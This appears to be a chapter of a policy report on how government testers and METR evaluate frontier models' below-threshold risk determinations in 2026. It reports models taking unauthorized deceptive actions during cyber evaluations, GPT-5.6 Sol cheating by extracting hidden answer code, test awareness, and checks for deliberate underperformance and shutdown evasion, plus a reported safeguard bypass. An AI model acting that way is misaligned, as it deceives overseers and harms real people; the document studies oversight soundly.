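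Bayes' theorem applies to the government's silence as it does to a failed test. The power of silence is the probability that the government would have objected to a wrong determination. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI was wrong to place Astra below Critical in biology. Suppose also that officials would never object to a correct determination. If there was a 30% chance that they would have objected to a wrong one, their silence lowers the 20% to about 15%. If there was a 90% chance, their silence lowers it to about 2%.

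Nobody outside government knows which of these is closer to the truth, because the institutes don't publish how often they object or what they would object to. The institutes could fix much of this without endorsing anything by announcing which areas they tested for each model, for how long, and on which version. Outsiders would then at least know whether the government had tested Astra's biology capabilities.

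## Official decisions and the time allowed for them

In June 2026, President Trump ordered American officials to start deciding whether particular models are above a danger threshold, which government testers had so far avoided doing. The threshold is the government's own and covers only cyber capabilities. The same process could in principle have produced official findings that a model is below the threshold. But officials have kept most of the process secret, and the decisions that became public were mostly about something else.

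### The order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. Officials use the benchmarks to measure AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides which models to designate after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other security officials. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has a say in designing the process but is not on the list of those the director consults about designations.

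Developers can use the framework to ask whether a model in development would count as covered. If so, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order does not authorize anyone to require a licence or prior approval for releasing a model.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could take part and give officials only three. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. The difference matters most for slow tests. Active Site's novices worked in the laboratory over a 58-day period, so a similar trial could fit into 90 days if researchers recruited the participants and prepared everything beforehand, but not into 30. Cyber tests are faster. Astra's attack on a browser took 41 hours, and testers could repeat a run of that length 17 times in 30 days,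 or more if they ran several at once. A month is probably enough for many of the cyber tests the order calls for, as long as they are ready on the first day.

However, the government has no deadline for its answer. A developer could ask whether its model is covered, hear nothing and release it. Wilson Sonsini also points out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and that a developer would have little chance of challenging a designation based on classified evidence.

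### When the NSA does not designate a model

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below its own cyber threshold, and the NSA director does not designate the model. It would be natural to conclude that the government agrees. But a model can lack a public designation for several reasons:

| Reason | What an outsider could conclude if they knew it |
|---|---|
| The developer never asked | Nothing |
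| Officials had not answered by the release date | Nothing |
| The framework does not cover models of this kind | Nothing |
| The NSA designated the model without announcing it | The model is above the government's threshold |
| The NSA tested the model and it scored too low | The model did not reach the government's threshold in these tests |

Only a completed test that the model failed could support a below-threshold finding. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a test took place, because the order doesn't require the NSA to announce its decisions.

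The government's threshold may also be higher or lower than the developer's, so the government's decision may not show whether the developer was right. For example, the developer's threshold might be 60 on a scale of cyber ability from 0 to 100. If the government's threshold is 50, a model that is truly below it is also below the developer's, and the government's finding supports the developer's determination. But the NSA would designate a model at 55, even though the developer was right that it was below 60. If the government's threshold is 80, a model at 70 would not be designated, even though the developer was wrong about it.

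Outsiders can't tell which of these cases applies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Outsiders would then know which models the government should have reviewed, but not what it found.

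If a developer asked for a determination and received a clear "no", that answer would be fairly close to an endorsement in cybersecurity, provided that the NSA's tests were strong. Without such an answer, a missing designation is better treated as no finding.

### How the government restricted Fable 5

The government restricted a model ten days after the order, before this process existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened.

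Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, the government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

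Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique described in the report. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to that model the next day.

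The government imposed the controls within three days of the release and lifted them 18 days later. Acting on a demonstrated problem is quicker than becoming satisfied that the problem is gone. The order did not prevent the controls, because its promise of no mandatory licensing does not extend to export controls, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had not been very dangerous. It tested several less capable models, which could find the same security flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. This is good evidence that these results gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else someone might have obtained with the same technique and more time, because the comparison covered only what was in the report.

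The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### What CAISI reportedly said about the safeguards

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is unusually high praise from a government tester, but it was reported by the company whose product was under review.

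CAISI could reasonably call the old safeguards very strong even though Amazon's researchers had already found a way around them, because the strength of a safeguard is a matter of degree. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. A claim that a model lacks a capability is much easier to refute, because it takes only one genuine success.

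Safeguards are easier to endorse after a short test. A safeguard is useful if it makes misuse slow and difficult, and the hours that skilled attackers spend without success are a rough measure of that difficulty. CAISI probably had less than three weeks to test the new safeguards, since Anthropic built the classifier in response to Amazon's report. That could be long enough to support a statement such as "our experts found no serious bypass in 200 hours". This would be a null result, and an attacker with a new idea might find a bypass in an afternoon. The statement would still be true and useful, as long as readers knew about the 200 hours.

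Anthropic's account does not give the length of CAISI's tests, the number of people involved or the other safeguards used for comparison, so a reader can't tell what "extraordinarily" means.

A shared scale for the severity of bypasses would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The companies would rate each bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A government tester could then report finding no bypass above a certain severity. Testers can also make the comparison with existing tools fairly quickly, by giving the same tasks to weaker models, as Anthropic did in June.

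CAISI's reported verdict does not support a finding that the model is below a danger threshold. Fable 5 needed strong cyber safeguards because the underlying model is very capable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Endorsing the safeguards means accepting that the model has this capability. The verdict also does not address whether the model is below CB-2, which concerns biological and chemical weapons.

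Anthropic has promised government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside them. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It might therefore not cover a model that Anthropic considers no stronger than an earlier one, even though Anthropic uses that comparison to place such models below a threshold.

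### GPT-5.6 and the permission that nobody granted

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House intervened in the release of another model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

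Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it was previewing, below the Critical level in cybersecurity. The White House's request did not show that this rating was wrong. Officials can think a model calls for caution without thinking it can attack hardened systems on its own, and OpenAI's lower threshold, High, already requires safeguards.

OpenAI planned the general release for 9 July, two weeks after the request was reported. The German broadcaster DW repeated an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. If so, government testers had examined a model with a cyber determination and the government had then allowed its release, which seems close to an endorsement.

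The White House rejected this interpretation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official denied that the administration had given a "green light" and said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official added that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Critics think the government does decide in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued in June 2026 that the order had created an involuntary system of prior approval, and pointed to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

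If the critics are right and officials do hold models back, outsiders can learn more from a release, because those officials are more likely to intervene when a determination is wrong. But even under a real licensing system, outsiders wouldn't know what the officials had concluded. They might have let GPT-5.6 through because they agreed that it was below Critical, because they trusted the safeguards, or because they thought two weeks gave defenders enough time to prepare.

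### The August framework and Astra

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August and went over it with AI companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

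Some details came from people who had attended the meeting or heard about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework appears to exclude models that anyone can download, which is a serious gap because developers can't strengthen the safeguards on those models after release.

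Companies were also reportedly told to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This mostly helps testers, because their results will probably apply to the product, but it means the testing happens when the company is most impatient to release. Nolan adds that the framework reportedly limits use of the model by the developer's own employees during the review. If so, a long review would interrupt the developer's work, perhaps including its own evaluations, and would give it another reason to offer fewer than 30 days.

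In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Astra went through a review before its release in September. He called it a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Axios does not report how long officials had the model or whether the NSA director designated it. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the meeting at the White House, so officials could have had the full 30 days only if they received Astra no later than the day of the meeting.

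Outsiders might not have learned much more about OpenAI's below-threshold determinations from a longer review, because the order concerns cyber capabilities and those determinations were about biology and AI self-improvement. The phrase "national security risks" could include biology, but there is no public sign that officials tested for biological risks.

### AISI's pause and the dispute over access

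British testers also lost time in the same months. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months because models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included inventing identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

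AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. These were sensible choices for finding out the most a model can do, but they also made the tests dangerous. Cutting the model off from the internet avoids the danger, but then a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. AISI instead began to build network controls and real-time monitoring, which should eventually let it run strong tests safely but took time to set up.

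Other testers may lose time in the same way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that American agencies published for such incidents, including shutting down the unwanted behaviour and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work. This is good advice, but a tester who follows it in the second week of a four-week window may not finish testing in time.

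In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, which made matters worse. One possible explanation is the order, which gives the US government access before any "other trusted partners" and a role in choosing them. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait until the US government has finished; otherwise it may get no early access. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and British officials did not respond to its questions.

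The request had evidently lapsed or changed by 12 October, when the British AI minister announced that AISI was testing the latest models. But the rule behind it remained unclear. On 13 October, Conner's list of unresolved questions included whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Losing one of two government testers can make a null result much less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold, and the American and British tests would each detect this with a probability of 0.6. After one null result, the chance is still about 9%. If the tests' mistakes are independent, both would miss a model above the threshold only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and two null results would lower the chance to about 4%. In practice, the second test would probably add less than this, because AISI and CAISI have worked together for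 years and may share some blind spots. Still, adding a second team with its own tasks and tools is one of the cheaper ways to strengthen a null result, and it works best if both teams have the model at the same time.

### What binding rules would change

The American and British arrangements both depend on the developer's cooperation. The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI systems, with significant penalties for violations. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the American approach as light-touch by comparison. They consider the British government's role in testing more established than the American one, though also voluntary. Legal powers can help a regulator get information that a company would rather withhold, but they don't make a test more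 likely to find a capability.

Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make reviews of AI models mandatory in the United States. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could get 30 more, still less than the 90 days in the reported draft of Trump's order.

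The bill would fix several weaknesses in the June order. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, so the NSA would examine some of the abilities that developers still determine to be below the threshold. Developers would also have to resubmit a model after substantial changes. Because they would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, a completed review with no recommendations would be better evidence than the government's silence about Astra.

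However, the developer could also release the model if the NSA missed its deadline. This protects companies from endless delays, but a model could then reach the public either because good tests found nothing or because nobody had finished them. People could learn something from the release only if the NSA said which had happened. A 60-day limit would also be too short for a new trial with novices, because even if the laboratory work just fitted, researchers would still have to analyse the results. The bill went to two House committees, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

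The administration has meanwhile preferred self-policing. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. A report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

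On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January. These dates concern the supervision of a company's controls, and government testers get no more time with a model under them.

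The White House's statement about the meeting included a reassuring judgment of the kind that testers have avoided. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government is therefore willing to say publicly that something is not very dangerous, at least when it can limit the claim to the near future and to widespread harm. But this claim was about existing discoveries, which experts could examine. To say the same about a model's abilities, officials would also have to account for what the model might do in attempts that nobody has made yet.

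## Reviewers who went beyond testing

No government tester has publicly endorsed a below-threshold determination, but METR, the non-profit evaluator that also tested Mythos 5, has come close more than once. It has written that particular models probably lack particular dangerous abilities, in one case after only three weeks of work. Besides test scores, METR used information from the developer, the trend in earlier models, and reasoning about what the harm would require.

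### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes METR's work on the model. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive as a "rogue" copy that acquires computing resources and evades shutdown. METR added that these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from the earlier model o3 to GPT-5.

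METR's main test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. Another increase of the same proportion as that from o3 to GPT-5 would bring the horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes, which gives a rough idea of the margin METR had in mind.

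METR also checked whether the failures were genuine. On at least seven tasks, GPT-5 never succeeded and METR was confident that the model, not the test, was at fault. An automated monitor checked the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. If the runs were independent, the zero-success bound would put the share of runs the monitor flags below about 0.4%. But if the monitor catches only one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. METR's staff also found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and once correctly named the METR task it was working on.

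METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined these tests. It therefore asked OpenAI to confirm several things that the tests could not show:

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI stated | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no direct training pressure pushed the model to disguise misaligned reasoning | The model has the ability but doesn't show it |
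| The model was not much better than existing ones at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and its reasoning should be as easy to monitor as METR assumed | The monitor misses a new kind of deception |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | Someone with better tools gets a much higher score |

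In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called this an "assurance checklist" and reported that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident in its results. An invented example shows how such answers can help. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time under good conditions, but the tester sees a 20% chance that something, such as an undisclosed tool, has distorted the test so that it would always miss the danger. The test's overall chance of catching a dangerous model is then 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If the developer's answers convince the tester that the chance of distortion is only 5%, that figure rises to about 86%. If the tester initially saw a 20% chance that the model was above the threshold, the chance that remains after a null result falls from 6.5% to 3.5% without any extra testing.

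METR's conclusion was still not an endorsement of OpenAI's determination that GPT-5 was below High in AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a good mid-career engineer, which could happen long before research became ten times as fast. So METR could have been right about the tenfold speed-up even if OpenAI was wrong to place GPT-5 below High.

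METR's work also came late. The risks it studied can arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it, so if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to add protections would already have passed. METR therefore wanted conclusions with enough margin to cover later models.

### An upper bound from a trend

METR developed this idea in November 2025, when it evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and then asked how far OpenAI's models might get in the next six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and took a value near the top of the resulting forecasts as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even a horizon of 20 hours too short for the harms it was studying.

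A benchmark score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, but METR used its scores as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. It had found that AI agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks. For example, agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This is a reasonable argument about software work, where METR had several years of experience with earlier models. But the objection remains that better tools might raise the score itself.

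METR addressed that objection by looking for ways it might have underestimated the model. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. The model appeared to do worse with OpenAI's Codex harness than with METR's. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. None of these checks brought the horizon near 20 hours.

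The link from the time horizon to a tenfold speed-up also rests on simple arithmetic. If people must spend a tenth of the original time reviewing and correcting the model's work, research can't become more than ten times as fast, even if the model works instantly. METR thought that reviewing code in detail would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require close to full automation with little oversight, and models that still failed many day-long tasks were unlikely to be reliable enough for that. This part of the case holds even if testers missed the model's best performance on individual tasks, provided its reliability stays low.

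The forecast assumed that the trend would continue. METR acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months and could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR also relied on another set of assurances from OpenAI, which it had "not independently verified".

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

By June 2026, the time-horizon test was close to its limits. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its own harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

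Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
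| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of them robust.

When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure makes sense for comparing models, but it can make a model look too weak when the aim is an upper bound. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem in biology by counting Astra's refusals as correct answers. Counting cheating as success would be equally cautious, but it gives an estimate too high for METR's tasks to measure. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

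METR had few long tasks to begin with. When it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer, and only five took 16 hours or more (METR, 2026). If a model attempts each of those five once and fails them all, METR can just about rule out a 50% success rate on tasks like these. If the model solves even one, METR can't rule that out, because a model that succeeds half the time would solve no more than one of the five about 19% of the time. Repeating the same five tasks would help only a little, because repeated attempts at a task tend to give similar results.

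METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is closer to an endorsement than anything in the government testers' public reports. METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

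This conclusion may well be right, but someone with the same benchmark scores and trend line could have reached it without running METR's tests. METR already thought the model was unlikely to be above Critical, and an inconclusive test gave it little reason to change that estimate. A tester who started with more doubt would still have had most of it afterward. METR also didn't address the lower threshold, High, and a comparison with rival models isn't enough to settle whether the model is below it.

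OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding that this review was a check for confidential material, and said the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

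### Reviewing the developer's argument

METR has also reviewed developers' own reports arguing that a risk is low. In this kind of review, the outside reviewer examines the report's reasoning and the internal evidence behind it, and runs few or no new tests.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early example. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other materials, and METR agreed with its assessment. Because METR saw both versions, it could judge whether Anthropic had removed anything important from the public one, which other readers could not do.

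In 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version dated 11 February and another on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 12 March 2026, METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in some places. The exchange took about a month, not much longer than the testing windows governments get.

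METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's argument about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. One problem was the survey evidence, because METR's research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. For example, in METR's 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before automating it completely.

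These criticisms matter for later models too, because Anthropic relied heavily on its staff's experience when it determined that Mythos 5 was below its research threshold. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published it, AISI had already reported on the stronger Mythos Preview.

METR found that the developer had not made its case, which differs from all three verdicts a tester can give on a determination. METR did more than report that it had found nothing wrong, but it did not show that the risk was high. A government tester could reach the same finding about a below-threshold determination within a few weeks, and under a "cannot rule out" default that would be enough to trigger stronger protections.

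For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn whether METR considered the redacted evidence important without seeing it. A government tester could include a similar statement in a report on biology, where the details of a test may be too dangerous to publish.

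A reviewer who runs no new tests mostly sees evidence the developer chose to collect, and a badly run experiment may look convincing in a written report. The reviewer can ask for more analysis, but can't discover a capability by reading about tests that missed it.

### How auditors express confidence

Accountants have had to decide how firmly to support a company's statements when they can't check everything. In *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board distinguishes two levels of confidence. The standard covers statements other than historical financial accounts, so its ideas fit a claim about an AI model fairly well.

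With *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company's statement is fair." With *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a conclusion in negative form, such as "based on this work, nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong."

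Endorsing a determination corresponds to reasonable assurance, and failing to refute it is closest to limited assurance. But limited assurance requires more than a failure to refute, because the auditor must plan the work to increase readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. If the auditor can't reach that level, and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be enough, the standard requires them to give no conclusion or to withdraw where the law allows.

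| Situation | Auditor's conclusion | Tester's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence supports the statement | Reasonable assurance | Endorses the determination |
| Meaningful but limited work finds no serious problem | Limited assurance | Fails to refute it, and explains how strong the tests were |
| The work was too weak to support either conclusion | No conclusion, or withdrawal | Should say that the tests do not bear on the determination |

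Under these rules, a tester who spent three days putting automated questions to a model that refused most of them probably could not give even limited assurance. The tester would have to say so instead of reporting that no danger had appeared. This would remove one of the easiest ways for a developer to misuse a null result.

The auditors' definition of risk is also close to the statistical idea of power. IAASB defines engagement risk as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the company's information is materially wrong. In model testing, that is roughly the chance that a tester would support a below-threshold determination for a model that is above the threshold. Auditors do not have to express this risk as a number, and they judge what level is acceptable in the circumstances.

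The appropriate level of assurance depends on the consequences of being wrong. According to *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, an error may have such serious consequences that only reasonable assurance is meaningful to readers. The guidance also mentions readers' expectations of quick, cheap work as a factor in planning limited assurance. When a model is tested before release, the possible consequences of an error call for reasonable assurance, but the schedule usually allows only limited assurance.

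METR's statements about GPT-5 and Sol are positive opinions, so they resemble reasonable assurance in form. But METR does not claim to follow the accountants' standard, and it relied partly on statements it had not checked. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports resemble what auditors call attestation, in which someone else makes the assessment and the auditor examines it. Its own evaluations resemble direct engagements, in which the auditor makes the assessment. A government tester could do both for the same model.

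### Graded assurance for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of this kind for AI. They want independent auditors, mostly private, to use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. Three of the paper's many contributors are from METR.

Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, the best existing practice when they wrote the paper, as a baseline, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At Level 2, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at how the company manages its risks. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues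 do not think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models probably belong near Level 1, since METR received much more than public access but took important statements on trust. A label like this would help readers who see only that "external testing" was consistent with a developer's view. It would not indicate how likely the tests were to find a particular ability, because an auditor could have excellent access to a company and still run a weak biology test.

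Brundage and colleagues also want every conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. The assumptions behind a below-threshold finding could include the checkpoint, the available tools and the token budget. Under this rule, an endorsement of GPT-5.6 Sol that assumed a particular harness would have needed to be reviewed in July, when OpenAI found that two settings tripled the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

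Outside evaluators may soon get deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). An embedded evaluator could start work before a model is finished, which would address METR's complaint that its evaluation of GPT-5 came too late. How much outsiders learn will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval.

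METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing companies' internal incidents and whether their agents could get away with serious harm. It also proposes measuring how much AI is speeding up a developer's own progress. Anthropic's research threshold depends on this speed-up, and Anthropic keeps most of the relevant measures private. An evaluator with access to them could check the speed-up, which no test of the model can show.

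### How far to trust the developer

All these methods depend on the developer to some extent. The assurances about GPT-5 came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that greatly improved the model's scores, METR would probably not have known. An outside review can even make things worse if it leads readers to mistake a company's unverified claim for an independent finding.

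One reply is that testers already have to trust the developer, because they usually can't tell whether the checkpoint they receive is the one the company will release, or whether the helpful-only version is as capable as the normal one. A checklist makes this dependence visible. It also calls for specific statements from the developer, such as that nobody suppressed a relevant ability. An employee or a later investigation could show that such a statement was false, so a false statement is riskier for the company than a vague one.

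Test results also offer some protection against false statements from OpenAI, because a false statement would have to be consistent with them. If OpenAI says that a model follows the trend, METR can compare that claim with its own measurement. This worked reasonably well for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had usable time horizon estimates. It worked much less well for Sol, because its estimates ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours and would have fit very different claims.

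These replies deal mainly with dishonesty, but a developer can also be wrong, as when it honestly says that it knows of no better technique shortly before somebody discovers one. More access won't solve this problem, but a wide margin below the danger threshold may help. METR's work on the earlier models was more convincing than its judgment on Sol partly because METR could show how far those models were from the level that worried it.

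Money is less of a concern with METR than with an ordinary auditor because METR accepts no payment for this work, though it depends on companies for access and has received free tokens from them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A government tester doesn't need a developer's fees, but under voluntary agreements it depends on the developer's cooperation as much as METR does.

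### What government testers could adopt

A government tester such as AISI could use METR's checklist almost immediately. It could send the developer the questions while it prepares its tests, before the model arrives. The developer would need to answer in writing and tell the tester if an answer changed. The tester could publish the questions and a summary of the answers, as METR did, even if the details stayed secret.

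AISI also has data for its own trend analysis, since it already tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It would have to account for the changes in tools and token budgets that made some of its earlier scores hard to compare. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has kept its tests consistent enough to do the same.

Governments may be better placed than METR to review unredacted reports in sensitive areas, because they can work in classified settings with specialists who already know which weapons information is secret. Staff time is the larger obstacle, since a review like the one of DeepMind's safety case takes several person-months, which CAISI could hardly spare for every important model.

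Neither AISI nor CAISI can currently force a developer to provide internal evidence. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, the NSA could ask many of METR's questions with legal authority. Lawmakers could also penalise false answers. Embedded government evaluators would go further, but the September pledges are company commitments and don't give either institute a right of access.

Biology would be the hardest area in which to copy METR's approach. METR's trend comes from software tasks, and its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover biological weapons or other misuse. To make the same kind of argument about CB-2, a government tester would need results from several generations of models on the same expert tasks, and evidence of how those results relate to work in a real laboratory. The tester would have to start collecting both well before the model's testing window opened.
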